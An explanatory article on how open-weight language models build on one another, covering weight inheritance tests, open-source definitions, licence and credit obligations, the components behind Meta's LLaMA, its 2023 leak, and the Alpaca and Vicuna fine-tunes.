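# How open-weight language models build on one another, and who gets the credit

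## What it means for one model to be built on another

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Making one from scratch takes a lot of computing, and many of the models that companies and researchers have released for download since 2023 started from somebody else's work. A developer can build on another company's model by training it further, copying its design, following its published recipe, running the company's software, or training a new model on text the existing model produced. These routes differ in how much work the developer still has to do and in how much evidence outsiders have of where the new model came from.

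### How a language model is made

Larch is an invented model with about 7 billion weights, the numbers learned in training that together determine how the model behaves. To keep the example realistic, Larch has the dimensions that *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists for OLMo-2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit research institute.

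Larch's developers begin with an architecture, the layout of the model's computations. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 100,352. Larch converts each token into a list of 4,096 numbers and passes the lists through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each list separately using 11,008 intermediate values called hidden units. After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the system uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

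These dimensions also settle how many weights there are. Attention uses four tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers in each layer and the feed-forward step three of 4,096 by 11,008. A vocabulary table sits at each end of the model. Ignoring some very small tables, the total is

$$32\,(4\times 4096^2 + 3\times 4096\times 11008) + 2\times 100352\times 4096 \approx 7.30\ \text{billion}.$$

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) compares the weights to dials that an algorithm adjusts during training. The weights start out random, so Larch produces gibberish. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, a program feeds in text and, at each position, computes the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability Larch gave to the token that comes next in the text. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

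The Allen Institute has published the whole process for a later model, Olmo 3, including its scale. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining the 7-billion-weight version on 5.93 trillion tokens, at about 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU, the type of chip used for this work. That comes to roughly 214,000 GPU-hours, or 24 years on a single chip. Further training used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and other high-quality material, and 50 billion that included long documents.

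A model at this point can continue a document but is poor at doing what a user asks. Fine-tuning, which is further and usually much shorter training for a purpose, fixes this. Olmo 3 was fine-tuned first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that score well on an automatic check more likely. For the larger version, which has 32 billion weights, the stages up to and including training on long documents took about 47 days, and the rest took about nine.

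Larch's developers end up with a file that, at two bytes per weight, takes up 14.6 gigabytes. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* documents the layout of a common format for such files, safetensors. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists each table's name, number type, shape and position. Everything after the header is raw numbers. The format has room for a free-text note where a developer could record the model's origins, but the weights themselves have no label showing where they came from. The file doesn't include the training text or the training program.

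### Five things a later model can take

A second company now wants a model for legal work, which it will call Sorrel. The cheapest way to make it is to download all of Larch's weights, a 14.6-gigabyte file, and continue training them. The company must still supply legal text and the computing to train on it, though for a narrow task that computing may be tiny beside those 214,000 GPU-hours. If the company also trains on a large body of general text, developers call this continued pretraining. Either way, Larch is the base model and Sorrel is a derivative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) also reserves the word "derivative" for models that inherit weights. The company could start from the version of Larch that had only been pretrained or from the one that already follows instructions.

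Weights leave the strongest trace of anything Sorrel could take, because they preserve the order of the hidden units. That order comes from the random starting weights. If you shuffle the 11,008 units in a layer and move the matching rows and columns of the tables with them, Larch gives exactly the same output. Ordinary further training changes the numbers but doesn't reorder the units. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) bases a test on this. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the pairing follows the original order. If the two models had separate random starts, the pairing should be a random shuffle, so researchers can calculate how unlikely the observed order would be by chance.

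Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 21 models, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One pair was Meta's Llama 2 and Llemma, a derivative trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what Llama 2 itself had received. A developer who wanted to hide the copying could defeat the test by shuffling the units, so the researchers built a second test that realigns the units first. It withstands such tricks but doesn't give an exact probability. Both tests require each model's weights, so outsiders can't run them if Sorrel's owner keeps its file private.

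The company might instead copy only Larch's architecture, which is the handful of dimensions above and the arrangement of the parts, a page or two of information. It would still have to do all the expensive work, because Sorrel would start from its own random weights and need its own trillions of tokens. Sorrel would then be trained from scratch and would not be a derivative. The header of Sorrel's file would list tables of the same shapes as Larch's, but matching shapes are not evidence that weights were copied. All 21 models in that test used Llama 2's architecture, and nine of them had independent starts. Everyday usage doesn't always distinguish copied architecture from copied weights. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) describes part of Olmo 3's structure as "inherited from OLMo2", where the inherited part was a layout.

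Larch's developers may also have published how they filtered the text, in what order they ran the training stages, and how large an adjustment they made at each step. Ettinger and colleagues report, for example, that the step-size setting for their 7-billion-weight model rises to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps and finishes at a tenth of that. A company can follow such a recipe without copying any files, but it has to write or find the code, collect the text and pay for the training. Outsiders can't reliably tell from the finished weights whether the company's engineers read the paper, so they depend on what the company chooses to cite.

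A company that builds on another's software copies files, such as the training program or the tokenizer. Very few developers write all of this themselves. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with their institute's own code, which relies on the widely used PyTorch library, and they reused a tokenizer that goes back to OpenAI's cl100k. The borrower still needs data, computing power and a set of weights. If it publishes its code, readers can find the old copyright notices and recognisable passages, but otherwise there may be no visible trace of the copying. A reused tokenizer is harder to hide in a downloadable model, because users need it to run the model and anyone can compare two vocabularies entry by entry.

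Finally, the company could ask Larch a million legal questions and train Sorrel on the answers. This is distillation, which copies only text. The company still needs computing power and a model to train, either from scratch or starting from a third party's weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of the model that wrote the answers if the two started from separate random weights, so comparing weights won't reveal the distillation. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from phrases the two models share or from the records of whoever served the answers. If the company ran a downloaded copy of Larch on its own machines, the company itself holds those records.

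Developers can borrow several of these things at once. A developer who takes Larch's weights usually takes its architecture too, because the weights fit no other layout, although it is possible to cut a model down and keep only parts of it. For example, Zhu and colleagues matched the layers of two small Llama 3.2 models to layers of the larger Llama 3.1-8B from which they came. Sorrel could also copy Larch's architecture, tokenizer and exact training recipe without using any of Larch's weights. A model's lineage includes all the earlier models, designs and methods behind it, so "Sorrel descends from Larch" is vague unless someone specifies which kind of descent they mean.

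### Open weights and open source

Sorrel's developers can use only what Larch's developers release. If that is only the weights, Larch is an open-weight model, and anyone can download, run and fine-tune it. Many people would call it open source, but that is a stronger claim.

The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, released a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. So that others can modify it properly, its developers must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". They don't have to release text they cannot legally share, but they must describe it, say where it came from and explain how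 they selected and processed it. The same test applies to "Open Source weights", so weights released alone don't qualify under any licence. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used models in one survey carry a licence the organisation has approved for software, but that this does not show that they meet the AI definition.

Few prominent releases come close. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe. The ten criteria printed beside that finding come from the Initiative's older definition for software, which has no data requirement, so the finding is best read against the 2024 definition. Complete releases do exist. Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code, and the Olmo 3 release includes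 the training text, the code and intermediate versions of the weights. Some releases fall in between. The European Open Source AI Index has separate entries for the data behind a base model and the data behind the finished product, which is useful when different developers made the two.

Disclosure of training data has also become rarer among the most downloaded models. In the sample that Longpre and colleagues studied, models with named and publicly available training data accounted for 79.3 percent of downloads up to 2022 and 39.8 percent in 2025. Even the 2025 figure may overstate disclosure, because the annotators judged a derivative only by the data its own developer had added. A fine-tune with a public dataset therefore counts as disclosed even if nobody outside the base model's developer knows what data the base was trained on.

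This makes a lineage harder to trace. Outsiders can use open weights to test whether Sorrel inherited Larch's numbers, but they would mostly have to rely on the data recipe to learn whether Sorrel's training text included a million of Larch's answers.

### Four forms of credit

The least visible form of credit is a licence notice. According to *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow people to use, modify, sell and redistribute a model as long as they keep the notice. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 also requires anyone who distributes copies to include a notice, in a text file that few users will ever open, with one sentence about the licence and the copyright.

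Naming the model is a much more public form of credit. The Llama 3.2 licence also requires developers to put "Llama" at the start of a new model's name if they train it using Llama 3.2 or its outputs and then distribute it or make it available. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, wants any product that uses its Kimi K3 model and has more than 100 million users or $20 million in monthly revenue to show the model's name on screen. Lambert, who helped build Olmo, says branding terms like these "largely have never stuck".

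Researchers cite papers by custom, and usually no contract requires it. Citation is the natural way to acknowledge a borrowed architecture or method, because the borrower may have copied nothing that a licence covers.

Sellers also owe it to their customers, more than to Larch's developers, to say which base model a product runs on. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose provenance they cannot fully examine. A law firm can hardly be cautious about Larch if it has heard only of Sorrel.

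Any of these can be due without the others. Suppose Larch has a permissive licence, and the company fine-tunes it to make Sorrel, keeps Sorrel on its own servers and sells access through a website. The company hands out no copies, so a condition on redistributed copies has little effect, and nothing obliges it to use Larch's name. Its customers still have a reasonable interest in knowing that Sorrel is built on Larch. If the company had instead copied only the architecture and written its own code, researchers would expect a citation, but the company could truthfully tell customers that the product runs on its own weights. And if Larch had terms like those of Llama 3.2, a Sorrel trained from scratch on Larch's answers would need "Larch" at the front of its name, even though it contained none of Larch's weights. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the earlier Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences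 did not allow developers to train other models on the outputs, so giving credit would not have made it permissible.

Meeting one obligation to an earlier model's developer does not meet the others. A company that gives Larch generous credit in its paper but leaves out the notice file has still broken the licence.

It is uncertain how much force the licences have. RedMonk, a technology analyst firm, points out in *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights, as a licence based on copyright requires. The Open Source Initiative's definition leaves the question open, allowing that weights may be "free by their nature". Objections to distillation therefore tend to rest on a service's terms of use. Lambert notes that courts have yet to test many of the custom conditions.

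Much of the record depends on the people who upload the models. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, each model's page has fields for its licence and base model and can link to a paper. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains how to fill in the fields, but many uploaders leave some blank. In the sample that Longpre and colleagues studied, 31 percent of downloads in 2025 went to models with no documented licence. The base-model field covers four relationships: a model can be a fine-tune, an adapter (a small set of extra weights that works on top of the base), a quantized version (the same weights at lower precision) or a merge of several models. All four involve another model's weights, so a company that took Larch's architecture or trained on its answers would have to say so elsewhere on the page.

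## The first LLaMA and the public research behind it

Meta trained the weights of its first LLaMA models from scratch, but almost everything else about the models came from work that others had already published. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) names most of these sources, so the borrowing is unusually easy to trace. The paper came out on 24 February 2023 with fourteen authors, all at Meta.

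### Open models before LLaMA

Developers shared weights long before LLaMA. RedMonk recounts that OpenAI released GPT-1 with its weights in 2018, then held back GPT-2 for nine months over worries about spam and offensive text before releasing it. OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, so outsiders who wanted to study the inside of such a model had to build one.

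EleutherAI, a research group that began as a collective of volunteers, released GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, in 2021 and a model with 20 billion in February 2022. In *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), Black, Biderman and colleagues said they believed the second was the largest model with public weights at the time, excluding designs that use only some of their weights for each piece of text. They released it under a permissive licence and published the training code. The training text, which EleutherAI had assembled from 22 sources, was also public, and *The Pile* (2021) puts its size at 825 gibibytes.

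In May 2022 Meta joined in with *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), which described a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion weights, the largest comparable to GPT-3. Meta also released the logbook in which its engineers recorded the problems they ran into. One of the engineers, Naman Goyal, later worked on LLaMA. In July 2022 BigScience, a large international collaboration, released *BLOOM* (2022), a multilingual model with 176 billion weights.

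These models were either weak or very hard to run. At two bytes per weight, OPT's largest version takes up 350 gigabytes, far more than any single GPU of the time could hold. The smaller ones did poorly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25 percent. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 33.6 percent and the 30-billion-weight OPT scored 26.1. Touvron and colleagues judged that no open model yet competed with the best models that Google and its laboratory DeepMind had described in papers but not released.

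### An architecture made of published parts

LLaMA's basic design is the Transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and most of the team worked at Google. The leading translation models at the time processed a sentence one word after another. The Transformer relies on attention instead, so chips can process every position in a training text at once. Larch, the invented example from earlier, uses this design, with its alternating attention and feed-forward steps.

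Touvron and colleagues list three changes to the 2017 transformer and name the model where they found each idea: GPT-3, Google's PaLM and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo.

The change Touvron and colleagues took from GPT-3 concerns normalisation, which rescales the lists of numbers passing through the model so that they don't grow or shrink out of control over dozens of layers. The original transformer normalised after each attention or feed-forward step, while LLaMA normalises before. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) contains a mathematical argument for the switch. With the original order, the first adjustments to the weights near the output are very large, and training becomes unstable unless the step size starts out tiny. Normalising first removes the problem, though Touvron and colleagues still raised the step size gradually over the first 2,000 training steps. It's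 hard to say who deserves credit for the change. According to EleutherAI, several groups proposed it, including a collaboration between Chinese academics and Microsoft Research Asia, and the 2017 transformer team had already used it but reported it inconsistently.

LLaMA also uses a simpler formula for the rescaling, RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. The two worked at the universities of Edinburgh and Zurich. For a list of $n$ numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$, the formula is

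$$\bar a_i=\frac{a_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(a)}\,g_i,\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(a)=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j^2},$$

where each $g_i$ is a weight that starts at 1 and changes in training. The list (1, 7) has a root mean square of 5, so it becomes (0.2, 1.4). So does (10, 70), because only the proportions matter. The older method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average and then divides by the standard deviation, which turns (1, 7) into (−1, 1). Zhang and Sennrich suspected that the subtraction did little good. When they left it out, their models performed about as well and took between 7 and 64 percent less time to run.

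From PaLM came the activation function SwiGLU, which changes the feed-forward step. A plain Transformer multiplies its list $x$ by a table of weights to get the hidden units, sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies by another table. SwiGLU calculates two values for each hidden unit and multiplies them together, so that one can turn the other up or down:

$$\big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW)\otimes xV\big)W_2,\qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

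Here $W$, $V$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, and ⊗ means multiplying entry by entry. Noam Shazeer, who had also worked on the original Transformer, proposed this formula in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). The extra table would make a model bigger, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third, and LLaMA's developers did the same. This is why Larch has 11,008 hidden units. A plain Transformer with lists of 4,096 numbers would normally have four times as many hidden units, 16,384. Two-thirds of that is 10,923, and 11,008 is the next multiple of 256.

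In Shazeer's tests, SwiGLU lowered the loss on unseen text from 1.677 to 1.636, a modest gain that required no extra computation. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for it as poorly understood.

The remaining change gives the model each token's position. In an attention step, the model computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and a list called a key for each token it can look back at. It multiplies the query and each key entry by entry and adds up the products, and a higher total means more attention. That total doesn't depend on word order, so the model needs another way to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

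Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, turns every query and key through an angle proportional to its position. If the lists had only two numbers, the one at position $m$ would become

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos m\theta & -\sin m\theta\\ \sin m\theta & \cos m\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\ x_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose θ is 30° and the query and key are both (1, 0). A query at position 5 turns through 150° and a key at position 3 through 90°. The angle between them is 60°, so the sum of products is cos 60°, or 0.5. If both tokens move 100 places later, the query and key turn by the same extra amount and the sum is still 0.5. Position therefore affects the sum only through the distance between the two tokens. The smallest LLaMA treats the 128 numbers in a query as 64 pairs, each turning at its own speed.

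Jianlin Su worked out rotary position embedding (RoPE) in a series of Chinese blog posts in early 2021. That April, Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, wrote it up as a paper, *RoFormer*. EleutherAI noticed the posts and, in the same month, published an explanation in English with working code and tests. In models of about 1.4 billion weights, the loss was 2.173 with RoPE and 2.240 with the method in GPT-3, and the models with RoPE learned about 30 percent faster. Touvron and colleagues cite *RoFormer* for the method and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo for the inspiration. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026) call RoPE a core component of modern Transformers in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*.

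### Borrowed text and software

LLaMA's developers used only publicly available text. They reused sources that other teams had trained on, and published the proportion of each. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 67 percent of the mixture. To remove duplicates, non-English pages and poor writing, the developers used CCNet, an earlier program from Meta researchers. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise pages like those Wikipedia cites, and discarded the rest.

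Another 15 percent was C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl that Google researchers made. GitHub code, Wikipedia in 20 languages, and books each supplied 4.5 percent. Scientific preprints made up 2.5 percent, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange 2 percent.

"Publicly available" covered quite different things. For code, the developers kept only projects under the permissive Apache, BSD and MIT licences. For books, they used Project Gutenberg, which they describe as in the public domain, and Books3, for which they make no such claim. Books3 was part of EleutherAI's Pile, and the references in *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) credit it to Shawn Presser, a developer who announced it on Twitter in 2020. Meta's paper cites the people who compiled the books but doesn't credit the people who wrote them.

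LLaMA's tokenizer used Google's SentencePiece program and byte-pair encoding, a method that Sennrich, the co-author of RMSNorm, had adapted for language in 2015. The team sped up attention with Meta's own xformers library, which drew on published work by outside researchers. The engineers also wrote part of the training calculation by hand to avoid repeating computation-heavy steps. With this software, the largest model processed about 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 GPUs, and one training run took about 21 days.

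### Training small models past the Chinchilla point

Touvron and colleagues took their approach to size from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. That team, at DeepMind, wanted to know how best to spend a fixed amount of computing. A developer can train a big model on a little text or a smaller model on more. If $N$ is the number of weights, which researchers usually call parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens, the number of arithmetic operations is about

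$$C\approx 6ND.$$

When making a prediction, the model uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic, bringing the total to about six operations per weight per token.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine computing budgets and trained models of different sizes at each. The final loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because very small models couldn't learn enough and very large ones were trained on too little text. The best size rose roughly with the square root of the budget, and so did the best amount of text, so a developer who doubles one should double the other. This works out at about 20 tokens per weight.

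Earlier work at OpenAI had recommended using most additional computing power to train larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with that advice to the OpenAI team using the same step-size schedule for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Companies had followed the earlier advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on the same amount of text.

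To test their prediction, the DeepMind team used the same amount of compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. This is strong evidence for the general point, though only one comparison at full scale.

The rule says how to get the lowest loss from a training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, and leaves out what the model costs to use afterwards. Touvron and colleagues made that cost their main concern. Hoffmann and colleagues had also fitted a formula to their results,

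$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

in which $L$ is the loss, $E$ is the part no model can remove, and $A$, $B$, α and β are positive constants. More text keeps shrinking the last term even when the model is small. The gains diminish, but they don't stop at 20 tokens per weight.

Touvron and colleagues give the example of a model with 10 billion weights, which should be trained on about 200 billion tokens according to the DeepMind results. That takes around 1.2 × 10²² operations. LLaMA-7B, which has 6.7 billion weights, was still improving after a trillion tokens, which took about 4.0 × 10²² operations, more than three times as many. But generating text needs only about two operations per weight for each token, so the smaller model saves 6.6 billion operations per token. If the two models were equally good, this saving would offset the extra training after about 4.3 trillion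 generated tokens. That is a lot for one laboratory, but easier to reach when thousands of people download the model. Everyone who ran it benefited from training that Meta paid for once.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per weight | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 | 1.0 | 149 | 82,432 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 | 1.0 | 77 | 135,168 |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 | 1.4 | 43 | 530,432 |
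| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 | 1.4 | 21 | 1,022,362 |

Only the smaller LLaMA models far exceeded the DeepMind ratio of training tokens to weights. LLaMA-65B almost exactly matches it and is close to Chinchilla in both size and amount of training text. Later developers used many more tokens per weight than LLaMA-7B did. For example, the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 was trained on more than 800 tokens per weight.

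### How LLaMA compared

The scores below, in percent, come from Touvron and colleagues. They copied the older models' figures from those models' own papers, so small gaps may reflect differences in how each team ran the tests. HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense, BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions, TriviaQA tests factual recall, and GSM8k contains school mathematics problems.

| Test | GPT-3 (175B) | LLaMA-13B | Chinchilla (70B) | PaLM (540B) | LLaMA-65B |
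|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| WinoGrande | 70.2 | 73.0 | 74.9 | 81.1 | 77.0 |
| BoolQ | 60.5 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 88.0 | 85.3 |
| TriviaQA | – | 56.6 | 55.4 | – | 68.2 |
| GSM8k | – | 17.8 | – | 56.5 | 50.9 |
| MMLU | 43.9 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 63.4 |

LLaMA-13B was the striking result for people outside the big laboratories. It ran on a single GPU and, with less than a thirteenth of GPT-3's weights, beat GPT-3 on five of the seven common-sense tests for which both have scores. On MMLU it scored slightly above GLM, a much larger open model that got 44.8 percent, and well above GPT-NeoX-20B, which fell just short of LLaMA-7B's 35.1 percent. Flan-T5-XXL, an open 11-billion-weight model that Google had fine-tuned on instructions, did better than LLaMA-13B, at 55.1 percent.

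LLaMA-65B's record was more mixed. It beat Chinchilla on all five common-sense tests that the two share. (The paper's text lists BoolQ as an exception, but its own scores put LLaMA ahead there too.) PaLM, with eight times as many weights, scored higher than LLaMA-65B on BoolQ, WinoGrande and GSM8k. On MMLU, LLaMA-65B trailed both. Touvron and colleagues suspected this was because they had trained on only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while the rival models had used up to two terabytes of books. Public text was good enough to make LLaMA competitive, but relying on it may have lowered the model's performance. In a single short experiment, fine-tuning the model on instructions raised its MMLU score to 68.9.

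### How much of LLaMA was Meta's own

In a post defending a later Chinese model, Yi-34B, EleutherAI pointed out that Meta had invented none of the architectural advances in Llama 2. The same is true of the first LLaMA, and Touvron and colleagues never suggested otherwise. On this view, Meta's contribution was to choose good existing components, train a model with them at scale and release it.

Choosing the parts was probably the smallest of these contributions, though it took some judgement, since many published improvements don't help when somebody else tries them. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared many of them in a common setting. SwiGLU lowered the loss from 1.865 to 1.806, but Swish on its own made no difference, and another activation function, ELU, made the results worse. That comparison was public two years before LLaMA,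 and PaLM had already combined SwiGLU with rotary embeddings, so Meta's team could pick from a fairly short list of changes known to work.

Scale was much harder to copy. The team estimated that the four runs that produced the released models used 777 megawatt-hours of electricity, out of about 2,638 for the whole project. More than two-thirds of the energy went to other work. Few universities could have paid for the four final runs, let alone the experiments leading up to them.

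The LLaMA paper contributed experimental findings as well as selection, scale and release. The DeepMind team had fitted its rule to models trained on at most about 500 billion tokens. Meta showed that a model of under 7 billion weights kept improving at twice that, and that a team could get close to the best closed models without private data. Both findings mattered to anyone planning a small open model. But Touvron and colleagues didn't report runs with the borrowed parts removed one at a time, so readers can't tell from the results how much of LLaMA's quality came from RoPE or SwiGLU and how much from the text and the long training.

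The release had the largest effect on other developers, even though Meta at first offered the weights only to researchers; somebody soon leaked them. Outsiders could already study earlier open models, but LLaMA-13B was about as good as GPT-3 and they could afford to fine-tune it. Meta also disclosed more about the training data for LLaMA than for Llama 2. EleutherAI, which considers training data the main difference between language models, notes that Meta described the Llama 2 data only as a new mix of text from public sources.

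Some of Meta's researchers took what they had learned to a new company. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both co-wrote the LLaMA paper, founded the French company Mistral AI with Arthur Mensch, who came from DeepMind. Fortune (2025) dates the founding to April 2023, two months after the paper. Lample became chief scientist, Lacroix chief technology officer and Mensch chief executive. Mensch had been a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, so Mistral's founders came from both the team that worked out the 20-token rule and the team that deliberately exceeded it. Mistral AI dates its first model, Mistral 7B, to 27 September 2023. Licences and citations would not normally record what the company owed to its founders' earlier experience.

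## Alpaca, Vicuna and the models trained from Llama's weights

Within five weeks of the LLaMA paper, two university-based teams had turned Meta's weights into chatbots, Alpaca and Vicuna, that people compared with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The final training cost each team a few hundred dollars at most. Both teams also used training text written by OpenAI's models, so they had to respect Meta's and OpenAI's terms.

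### The leak

Meta shared the LLaMA weights with researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, approving applicants case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. A week after the release, on Friday 3 March 2023, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that copies spread quickly. One person proposed adding the link to Meta's own code page. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

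Meta didn't deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the policy of sharing models with researchers. The company also tried to get copies removed, though the files were already on too many computers to recall. In a notice of 21 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub, a site for sharing code, to take down llama-dl, a project for downloading the weights. Its owner was Shawn Presser, the developer who had announced Books3 in 2020, and Meta had used that collection of books to train the model. A counter-notice dated 31 March denied that the project infringed any copyright.

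Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", because most of the public still had no easy access to the model but anyone with bad intentions could find it.

Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June. In their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), they accepted that open models help research and competition, but argued that Meta "should have known" the weights would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak and whether it had assessed the risks beforehand. They also pointed out that LLaMA wrote a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused. OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT to turn down such requests, but LLaMA was a base model without such training.

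Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science. Six weeks later, Meta released the next version of Llama to almost everyone.

### Alpaca

Ten days after the leak, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) described how a Stanford team with an academic budget had taught LLaMA-7B to follow instructions. To fine-tune a base model this way, the team needed thousands of example instructions with good answers, and paying people to write them is expensive.

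To train Alpaca, Stanford researchers started with 175 examples that people had written for an earlier research project, Self-Instruct. They repeatedly prompted text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, with some of these and asked it to produce more instructions like them, with answers. This gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the generated examples for three hours on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, which cost less than $100. The fine-tuning took 24 GPU-hours, while Meta's pretraining of the model had taken about 3,400 times as many.

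To evaluate Alpaca, the five student authors compared its answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The result surprised the team, but the test was fairly weak because the judges had built Alpaca themselves and the instructions covered things like emails and social media posts, where a fluent answer is usually a good one. Alpaca did worse on facts. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma had replaced it in 1974.

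Taori and colleagues wrote that Alpaca "depends directly and critically on existing works" and thanked Meta for the weights, the Self-Instruct team for the method, Hugging Face for the training code and OpenAI for "paving the path". They also banned commercial use, because Meta's licence for LLaMA was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and the team had not built adequate safety measures.

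The Stanford team published its code and its 52,000 examples immediately but asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights. Its code page later included a "weight diff", a file of the differences between LLaMA's weights and Alpaca's. If a weight was 0.31 in LLaMA and 0.33 in Alpaca, the file recorded 0.02. People who already had LLaMA could add these differences to its weights to get Alpaca, so the team didn't have to distribute Meta's weights.

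The senators' letter cited Alpaca as a warning, reporting that Stanford had taken the chatbot down for giving incorrect and troubling answers. The team took down only the public demonstration, giving hosting costs and inadequate content filters as its reasons, and said the demonstration had mostly served its purpose.

### Vicuna

Vicuna followed on 30 March. Its developers, a group called LMSYS with members at Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities, started from the larger LLaMA-13B. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes training it on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. These were longer and more varied than Alpaca's single questions and answers, and LMSYS didn't have to pay OpenAI for them.

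LMSYS adapted Alpaca's training code, so Vicuna also built on Stanford's work. LMSYS raised the maximum sequence length from 512 tokens to 2,048 and computed the loss only on the chatbot's side of each conversation, so that Vicuna learned to imitate ChatGPT's answers rather than its users' questions. Training took a day on eight A100s. LMSYS cut the cost from about $1,000 to $300 by renting spare machines that the cloud company could take back at any time.

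The announcement's title credited Vicuna with "90%* ChatGPT Quality", and the asterisk led to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". LMSYS had GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, write 80 questions in eight categories. GPT-4 then read pairs of answers and scored each answer out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638 points, 92 percent of ChatGPT's 693.

A ratio of total scores makes models look closer in quality than they are. GPT-4 gave LLaMA-13B, with no fine-tuning, 513 points to Vicuna's 694, or 74 percent, even though the base model often failed to do what a question asked. Vicuna also did worse in the individual comparisons than the headline ratio suggests. GPT-4 rated its answer as good as ChatGPT's or better on 45 percent of the questions, and preferred ChatGPT's on the rest. LMSYS also noticed that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code.

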